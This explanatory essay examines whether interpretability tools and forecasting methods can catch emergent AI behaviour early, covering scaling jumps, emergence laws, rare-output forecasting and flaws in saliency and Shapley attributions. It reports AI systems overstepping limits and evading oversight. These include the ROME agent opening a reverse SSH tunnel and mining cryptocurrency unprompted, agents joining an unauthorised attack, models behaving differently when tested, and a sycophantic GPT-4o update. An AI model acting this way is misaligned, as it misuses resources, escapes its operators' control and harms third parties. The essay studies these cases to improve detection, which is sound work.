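# Whether interpretability tools can detect emergent behaviour in AI systems before it becomes risky

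## What emergent behaviour is and what early detection requires

Emergent behaviour in an AI system is behaviour that its developers did not design and that smaller or earlier versions did not show. Interpretability is the study of what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. In practice, researchers examine the numbers inside the model as well as its answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that many researchers hope this work will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour. Whether it can do so early enough depends a good deal on how "emergent", "early" and "warning" are defined.

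*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an unusually clear case of emergent behaviour in ROME, a language model that writes code, runs it and operates other software. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers used to train the model. The servers were trying to reach the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers suspected a misconfigured setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and when the engineers matched the firewall's timestamps against their logs, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code. In one episode the model had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside machine back in. It had also diverted processors meant for training to mining. No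 task prompt had asked for tunnels or mining, and the tasks did not need them. The engineers write that the first signal came "not from training curves but from production-grade security telemetry".

### Networks, training and activations

Nobody programmed ROME to mine, because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, change during training and then stay fixed. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Between input and output is a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers, called activations, differ with every input, and they are what most interpretability tools read.

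In pretraining, developers run the model over enormous quantities of text while an algorithm compares its predictions with the token that came next. The training loss measures the error. For a single token it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many times. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, which researchers can compare to see how the model changed.

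Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company usually fine-tunes ChatGPT's pretrained model on good answers written by people or by existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, so anyone who monitored only pretraining would miss much of what changes in a model.

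### Four kinds of emergence

In the study of complex systems, "emergence" describes wholes that are hard to predict from their parts, such as ant colonies and market prices. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that everything a neural network learns is emergent in this sense, since developers specify only the structure and the training algorithm. This sense is too broad to be useful for early warning. Four narrower uses of the word are more helpful, and they differ in what has to change before the new behaviour appears.

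In the best-known use of the term, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and conclude from it that nobody can predict such an ability by extending the performance curve of smaller models. (CSET observes that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the argument relies on both.) Their charts plot test scores against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, with one point per model. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters.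 Google's LaMDA models didn't jump until about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

The scale at which an ability appears can vary between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did little better than guessing, while PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with only 62 billion, perhaps because of better data. They also describe a failure that experts misread. Even the largest GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. A version of PaLM with 540 billion parameters later managed the task without the redesign they had suggested. Training loss, meanwhile, falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) treats this combination of predictable overall improvement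 and unpredictable specific abilities as the central difficulty for anyone releasing these systems. Researchers still dispute whether the jumps reflect real changes in the models or result from all-or-nothing scoring, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

Abilities can also appear abruptly within a single training run. The chart may have the same shape, but its horizontal axis counts training steps, and each point is a checkpoint of one model. Abilities can emerge even when size stays the same. Wei and colleagues cite linguistic research in which models acquired rules of syntax once examples passed a certain frequency in the training data, with parameters and compute held constant. Checkpoints give researchers a considerable advantage for detection. Developers train models of different sizes separately, but the checkpoint at step 20,000 develops directly from the one at step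 10,000, so researchers can follow a structure in the parameters from one to the other.

A third use covers tendencies that appear after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". But the habit also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. During training, use of these words rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers where the personality was switched off. Emergent misalignment is a harmful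 form of this spread, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

Finally, behaviour can arise from interactions among many agents (models that take actions through software tools). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in internal security tests gathered on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. A message board is outside the agents' networks, so a tool that reads the activations of one agent at a time may reveal only part of what the group is doing.

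### Capability and tendency

A capability is something a model can do when given some instruction. A tendency is what the model does when nobody has asked for it, or when it could act in several ways. ROME's training data included system administration and other terminal work, so the ability to open a tunnel was close to what the engineers wanted, but they were surprised that the model used it without being asked.

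The two require different evidence. To show that a model has a capability, a tester needs the instruction that best brings it out, and may not have found it. CSET notes that models became much better at mathematics, without further training, when people began asking them to reason step by step. Users discovered this in GPT-3, and *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that no known procedure could have ruled out such a surprise beforehand. A capability can therefore go unnoticed in a finished model for months.

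Tendencies are difficult to assess because they depend on circumstances, including whether the situation looks like a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. Serious harm requires a capability together with either the tendency to use it or a person who asks for it. Investigators who find signs inside a model that it knows how to carry out a harmful act therefore learn little about whether it will do so unprompted. If they check for an inclination and find none, they still know little about what a determined user could extract.

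### Looking inside, explaining outputs and testing from outside

Explainable AI is the wider field of methods that make an AI system's outputs understandable to people, and interpretability overlaps with it. Many established methods in explainable AI, such as SHAP and LIME, score each part of an input for its influence on one output. Barez and colleagues classify these methods as input attribution, which identifies the inputs that matter but not the computation that connects them to the output. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability that tries to recover this computation, and it tests its findings by altering the network's internals and observing what changes.

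Behavioural evaluation tests a model from outside, recording what it does without examining its internals. In a case like ROME's, a behavioural test would run thousands of coding tasks and count how often the model opened a tunnel. Input attribution would rank the words of a task prompt by their influence on the command that opened the tunnel. An interpretability researcher would look in the activations for a representation of getting past a network restriction, then suppress it to see whether the model still issues the command.

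Tests of a model's outward behaviour are fast and cheap, and developers will keep using them. They can confirm that a capability is present but cannot establish that it is absent. Barez and colleagues add that two models with identical answers may reach them by quite different computations, one of them a brittle shortcut that fails in new conditions, and that a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. These are good reasons to look inside the model, but they are not yet evidence that doing so works, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested. They count proof of absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, but they also warn that an internal explanation often captures one pathway to a behaviour and misses others. Finding no sign of a capability inside the model therefore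 leaves much the same uncertainty as finding none in behavioural tests. Internal inspection also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders often do not have.

### Three meanings of "before"

The phrase "before it becomes risky" can refer to three different moments, and a tool that helps at one may be useless at another.

The earliest warning would come before developers train the model. It would be the most useful, because they could still change the plan, prepare safeguards or decide against training. But interpretability tools have the least to work with at this stage, because the model does not exist yet. Researchers have only smaller or older related models, the training data and the planned compute budget.

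The next opportunity for detection is during training, before the behaviour appears in the model's outputs. At this stage, investigators can examine checkpoints. They would look for an internal change that reliably precedes the outward one, early enough for developers to stop the run, remove data or correct a reward.

The third sense of "early" is after the behaviour exists but before it has done harm. Developers can inspect a finished model before release, or monitor it in use and interrupt it. This is detection rather than prediction. It is easier, and for many purposes it would be enough. But harm can follow soon after a behaviour appears. ROME's engineers caught the mining while the model was still in training, but by then it had consumed computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The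 company completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. It responded quickly, but too late for the detection to count as early in any of the three senses.

### What an early warning has to achieve

Barez and colleagues name evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the most pressing open problems in interpretability. The requirements for alarms in medicine or earthquake monitoring apply well enough to early detection of emergent behaviour in AI systems.

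A warning is early enough only if it leaves time to respond. OpenAI first measured the rise in its models' mentions of goblins in November 2025 and retired the personality behind it in March 2026. By the time the company found the cause, it was already training its next model, GPT-5.5, which picked up the same habit and needed an added instruction to limit it. This habit was harmless, but a dangerous one on the same timetable would also have spread to the next model while investigators were still studying the old one.

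A detector should also miss few real cases and raise few false alarms, but making it more sensitive to catch more real cases also produces more false alarms. This balance is harder to strike when dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of dangerous conversations and only 1% of harmless ones. Over a million conversations, it would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss). A detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise more false alarms than its operators can handle.

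Early detection also requires someone to specify the signal in advance, because most signals look better when the search for them starts from a known result. Evidence is retrospective if researchers find the signal after they know the outcome, and prospective if they specify it beforehand and then test it. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and the company later wrote that it should have paid closer attention. The remark looks like a warning in hindsight, but at the time evaluations and a user trial were favourable, and nobody had agreed that such unease would stop a launch. OpenAI also does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

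The hardest requirement is detecting behaviours that nobody has named. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-deployment tests tracked it. Nobody would have thought to write a test for goblins. CSET points out that people cannot predict capabilities they did not think to measure. Some interpretability tools require the investigator to supply the concept in advance, while others search the network for whatever it has learned. Barez and colleagues think that tools that search may suit safety work better, because much of the worry concerns unknown failures. But an open-ended search returns many findings, and somebody has to work out which of them matter before the lead time runs out.

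## Forecasting jumps in capability from outside the model

Developers can forecast some properties of a model before they train it, without examining the inside of any network. To be worth using for early warning, interpretability tools have to improve on these forecasts. The most reliable forecast is of training loss. As Biderman, Khan and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026), a developer who knows a model's size and compute budget can predict its final loss with reasonable accuracy, and companies use these predictions to plan training runs and to notice early when a run is going wrong. Particular abilities are harder to forecast because they can stay absent while the loss falls and then appear within a narrow range of scale.

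### Why average loss falls smoothly

Each tenfold increase in a model's size cuts its loss by roughly the same proportion, a relationship called a power law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain how such a regular curve could conceal sudden changes. They suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. They also suppose that models learn the most widely useful quanta first, and that usefulness follows a power law too, with the chance that a piece of text calls for the *k*-th most useful one proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

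The smooth curve comes from adding up the loss from every skill the model still lacks. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text requires it, the avoidable loss of a model with the first *n* skills is that amount multiplied by the share of text that requires skill *n*+1 or any later one. This share shrinks in proportion to *n*^−α. If each skill also occupies about the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger holds ten times as many skills, so the loss follows a power law in size as well. With α at 0.4, text requires the hundredth skill about 630 times less often than the first, so a model could acquire it suddenly with little change in its average loss.

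To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of an artificial puzzle. In each version, the task was to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. Some versions came up far more often than others, following the power law. The loss on any one version stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the total loss fell smoothly.

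The evidence from real text is less clear. The same researchers measured the loss on about ten million tokens for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Average loss followed a power law across the six smaller models, falling by about 17% for each tenfold increase in size, but the seventh and largest did not fit. The loss dropped at one particular size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes, which the researchers attribute to tokens that draw on several skills at once. That may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a smooth curve for a single token can always be explained by assuming enough small skills.

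Other work disputes the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with the number of training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews accounts in which skills depend on one another, including evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The order matters for warning because a model will learn a rare and dangerous skill late if frequency alone sets the order, but could learn it soon after the last missing component if prerequisites do.

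A lack of data can also keep a model from learning a skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives that a model needs a minimum number of distinct examples to learn a skill, and repeating the same text doesn't supply new ones. A larger model trained on the same text may therefore gain little, while a modestly sized model with a new source of data could gain a good deal, which a forecast based only on model size would miss.

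### How scoring can produce a jump

Some jumps may come from how researchers mark the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported cases arise when a test gives no partial credit. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

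| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, a moderate rise in per-token accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.95, raises the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%. The same scoring hides progress in weaker models. At 0.5 per token, a model gets about one answer in a thousand fully right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 200 questions. The number of wrong tokens is a better measure of progress because it falls steadily as per-token accuracy rises.

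Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which they acknowledge is not literally true, but accuracy fell with answer length roughly as it predicts.

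They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher identified there appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading. For the LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns to the options. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* rejects the claim that the jumps disappear and objects that the BIG-Bench analysis set a very strict threshold for counting a result as emergent.

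Even if the argument about scoring is correct, its value for forecasting depends on when someone finds the smooth measure. CSET points out that researchers devised the alternative measures after they had seen the jumps. It also notes that the strict measure is often the one that matters in practice, since a model that can almost do a task may be hardly more useful than one that can't do it at all. The same is true of harm, where the operator of a server wants to know when a program that can almost break in will be able to do so. A smooth measure could help predict this if someone had chosen it and tracked it from the start.

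### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Some abrupt changes remain even when tests give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size or compute. Models with the same loss scored about equally, regardless of size.

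On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU (a multiple-choice examination covering many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and their Chinese counterparts, so they are closer to two kinds of task than four. Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with continuous measures, and the probability that a model gave to the correct option showed the same turning point.

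The Brier score improved before the turning point, but this may not support Schaeffer and colleagues, because the improvement can come from a model spreading its probabilities more evenly without any better idea of the answer. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% on every question gets a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than this until the loss reached the threshold. Du and colleagues found that performance stays flat and then climbs more gradually than the word "jump" suggests. A forecaster can't tell from the flat stretch where the climb will begin. The threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to other training texts, and the threshold for a new task is unknown until some model has crossed it.

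In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden changes hidden by a smooth average loss. They recorded the loss on each example throughout training and grouped examples whose losses fell together, on the assumption that these rely on the same skill. But one example may need several skills, and its total loss combines their effects. The researchers therefore also split each change in loss into contributions from movement along particular directions in the model's parameter space, and grouped the examples again for each direction.

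The researchers tried this on a model with nine million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by total loss separated the digit positions but missed the skill of carrying a one, since only 51% of examples in the best group involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction raised that figure to 97%. About 36% of the groups found by direction improved suddenly after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups found from total loss did. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the same method picked out grammatical patterns, such as when to expect "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Both models are tiny, and the researchers say the main obstacles to using the method on larger ones are its need for frequent checkpoints and heavy computation.

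### The same size of model with different random seeds

The random seed is the number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Two models that differ only in their seeds can end up with different abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined tasks that require a model to handle longer inputs than it saw in training. The scores of models of the same size but with different seeds tended to fall into two clusters, one high and one low. A researcher who trains only one model at each size will therefore see a smooth curve if successive models land in the same cluster, but a sudden jump, which looks like emergence, if one lands in the high cluster after its predecessors landed in the low one.

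*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) repeated the exercise with Pythia models, using ten seeds. The task was to complete a repeated string of numbers. Larger models were more likely to learn it and learned it earlier on average, but the outcome depended heavily on the seed. In one model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose quickly to about 0.6. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump. The post traces it to a change in the model's internal connections.

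The 2026 experiments seem to conflict with the finding that loss determines performance, since models of the same size reached similar training losses but differed greatly in what they could do. A likely reason is that Du and colleagues used broad tests, in which many small differences between models cancel out, while copying a string is one narrow skill. If so, loss predicts average scores on broad tests better than it predicts a specific dangerous ability, which is closer to a narrow skill.

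Near the threshold for a jump in capability, a forecast should be a probability. A company that trains one very large model sees only one result, and it cannot afford to train ten more to find out how typical that result was.

### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning weaker models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to forecast a jump before it happens. It tests whether researchers who have only models that perform at chance on a task can predict when later models will begin to succeed. The method relies on the observation that models fine-tuned on the task begin to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning data makes this happen earlier still.

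To turn the observation into a forecast, Snell and colleagues describe performance with a line that is flat and then slopes upward:

Performance = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score at chance, *A* is the slope and *E* is the loss at which improvement starts. They fine-tune many checkpoints on different amounts of data, *D*, and fit an "emergence law" that describes how the starting point moves:

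*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*

The fit gives the constants *k*, α and *C*. The final step extends the curve back to a very small *D*, equal to the handful of examples a prompt would contain. The value of *E* there is the forecast for a model with no fine-tuning on the task.

For the main test they used OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of models. They fitted the law only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance, then checked the forecasts against the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). All four forecasts of the starting point fell within 0.1 nats of the true value. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.1 means that the better model gives the correct token about a 10%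 higher probability on average.

The researchers then withheld more of the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still work. The lead, measured in training compute, was 4.3 times for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is for the earliest successful forecast, although a slightly later one just missed the 0.1 limit.

This is better evidence than a pattern found in hindsight, because the larger models played no part in the fit. But it is not fully prospective, because other people had already trained those models, and Snell and colleagues compared alternative formulas on the same four tasks they used to judge accuracy. They made one forecast whose answer nobody knew. Even the largest of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems from APPS, a difficult programming test. The emergence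 law predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Snell and colleagues had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

The APPS forecast put the starting point only 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it would have taken a model more than four times as large. An error of 0.1 nats at that scale could therefore make the predicted model size wrong by a considerable factor. A fourfold lead in compute is also smaller than the roughly fivefold gap between GPT-3 and LaMDA on the arithmetic test that Wei and colleagues plotted.

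A 2025 extension, *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, applied the method to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects. Fine-tuning two models, with eight and 14 billion parameters, raised their success rates to as much as 44%, compared with 5% without it. The fitted curves explained 95% of the variation in results for one model and 99% for the other, with typical errors of about two percentage points and one percentage point. The fits are close, and the task is much more like real work than multiple-choice questions are. They would be stronger evidence that the method can forecast if the same curves had correctly predicted the results of larger models not used in the fitting, as the OpenLLaMA curves did.

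Forecasting becomes much easier once a model has begun to succeed at a task. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead with work by OpenAI that predicted performance past this point from models with a thousandth of the compute. Biderman and colleagues report that by 2026 researchers had extended such predictions to some further benchmarks, but that predicting abilities in general, and behaviours that bear on safety, remained an open problem. They also cite evidence that, at least for memorisation, checkpoints from partway through a model's own training were better predictors of what it would finally memorise than smaller finished models were.

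### Rare outputs at the scale of deployment

Wider use can also reveal unexpected behaviour without any change in the model. A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send many millions, so an output too rare to appear in testing can occur regularly. For each test query, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that the model produces the unwanted output, rather than recording only whether it did. This is called the elicitation probability. For many queries it is small but not zero, often below 1%.

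Most of the risk at deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method tracks how those top values grow as the number of queries increases. The level that only one query in 100 exceeds indicates the worst to expect among 100 queries, and likewise for one in 10,000. If these levels rise regularly within the test sample, the researchers can extend the trend to numbers of queries too large to test.

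Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance, and the worst in 10,000 has a one-in-100 chance. If the pattern continues, a million queries would include one that produces the instructions almost every time. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 10,000 queries would probably see no dangerous instructions.

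As in the ten-token example, a measure with partial credit shows a trend that a count of failures would miss. But the extrapolation assumes that the test queries resemble those users will send. If people discover a new way of asking and share it, the top of the range can move faster than any trend in the old sample.

### What a forecaster must specify first

All these forecasts start from a behaviour that somebody has named and can score. Scoring is easy for an ability such as solving mathematics problems, because large sets of questions with answers already exist, but it is often difficult for dangerous abilities. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which teams spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans for biological attacks, some of them with a language model's help, to find out whether the model made a difference. The trials took almost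 a year to develop and carry out after the release of GPT-4. It is hard to think of a smooth, easily run measure that researchers could have used to predict at what scale such a trial would start to show an effect.

An emergence law also requires training data from which weaker models can learn the task, often at least a few hundred examples. Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning will work as well for agents that have to combine many skills. The method is also poorly suited to predicting what a model will tend to do. Training a model to open unauthorised tunnels would show how soon it could learn to do so, but would give little evidence about whether a model like ROME would start doing it during a coding task.

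The grouping method of Kangaslahti and colleagues comes closest to working without a named task. It sorts examples by how the model learns them, and a person labels the groups afterwards. But it builds the groups from the checkpoints of a finished training run, so it finds breakthroughs only after they happen.

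## Methods that explain single outputs

Input attribution, the older and still most widely used branch of explainable AI, estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. It needs only one model and one output, whereas forecasting from test results requires a series of models. If a particular sentence in a prompt scored highly, investigators could look for other prompts with similar wording. This would help only if the scores are a good guide to what the model does when the input changes.

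### Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive a chosen output of a model, such as an image classifier's score for "dog", is to each part of a given input. For an image, the algorithm computes a gradient for each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It displays the gradients as a second image, with the most influential pixels brightest. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used early maps of this kind to help separate the object in a photograph from its background.

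Gradients measure only the effects of small changes. If a classifier already gives "dog" a probability close to 1, altering one pixel may make almost no difference, even in the part of the picture that matters most. A variant called Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging each pixel's gradient along a straight path from a baseline the user chooses, often an all-black image, to the real image. The algorithm then multiplies this average by the pixel's total change in value to get the pixel's score.

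LIME needs no gradients, so it works on any model that a user can query. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, demonstrated it on a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain one decision, LIME makes many copies of the message, deletes random words from each, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, with one weight per word, and gives the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The user receives a short list of words with positive or negative weights. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

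Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a method called SHAP on them, with the parts of the input as players and the model's output as the payout. The score of part *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ *s*! · (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

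Here *n* is the number of parts, the sum runs over every set *S* of parts that excludes *i*, and *s* is the number of parts in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it receives only the parts in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The result is the average change in the output from adding part *i*, taken over every order in which the parts can be added one at a time.

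Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, one for each part of the input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and a fixed starting value must add up to the output, an absent part must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes no less than before to every combination of the other parts. But most models cannot accept an input with gaps, so the user has to decide what to put in place of the missing parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Shapley values are unique only after the user has made this choice, which affects the result.

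### Two functions with the same scores

Models that behave differently can receive identical Shapley values. For example, *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ and *g* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 have the same Shapley values when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Output of *f* | Output of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

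The two inputs can be added in either order. In *f*, *x*₁ adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.5. In *g*, it adds 0.5 either way, so its score is also 0.5. The same holds for *x*₂.

Suppose the output is the probability that an agent opens a tunnel, *x*₁ is 1 if a firewall blocks its task, and *x*₂ is 1 if the prompt sets a tight deadline. Removing the deadline lowers the probability to 0 if the agent behaves like *f*, but only to 0.5 if it behaves like *g*. An operator who had only the scores could not tell which function the agent follows. The software evaluates both functions at (1, 0) to compute the scores, but the averaging discards the difference. Integrated Gradients also gives each input 0.5 in both functions. A plain gradient at (1, 1) separates the two functions, since it is 1 for each input of *f* and 0.5 for each input of *g*.

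### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Some saliency maps have a more basic fault, which is that they can stay nearly the same when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps after each step. By the end the network retained nothing it had learned, so any map that reflected its learning should have changed. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, did change. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps as before. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately.

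In a second test, researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training set but did no better than chance on new images. The Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar images. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so people can easily mistake it for an explanation.

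*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task and the data. In its tests, each picture contained more than one object, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The method can therefore work, but users have no easy way to know when it does, because nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary network would look like. The original failure matters for early detection because someone comparing maps from successive checkpoints could see much the same picture before and after the model had learned something new.

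### What the scores fail to predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem with *f* and *g* is much more general. Suppose a user wants to know whether increasing one input would raise or lower a model's output, and knows only that input's score. Any rule the user adopts has one guaranteed success rate on models whose output would rise and another on models whose output would fall. They showed that these two rates cannot add up to more than 100%, which is the total a coin toss achieves with 50% on each.

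The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity requires that, if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. The input must also be able to vary continuously (or take more than a few values), some baseline examples must lie outside the range of changes in question, and the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with bends outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. For any local behaviour and any score, there is then a model that has both, because its behaviour far from the input can be adjusted to produce that score. The theorem does not cover linear models, and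 plain gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes.

To test whether this problem also occurs outside the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three collections of images, and compared the scores with what the networks did when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than that on tables, but no method did on images. The experiments show that the problem occurs in practice, but the networks were small and none was a language model, so the results don't show how often it would arise in ChatGPT. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives a similar failure for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring whole groups instead.

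Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again instead. They calculate that a test of whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a classifier would need about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this approach suits a specific question better than an open-ended search.

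### Models that people can read directly

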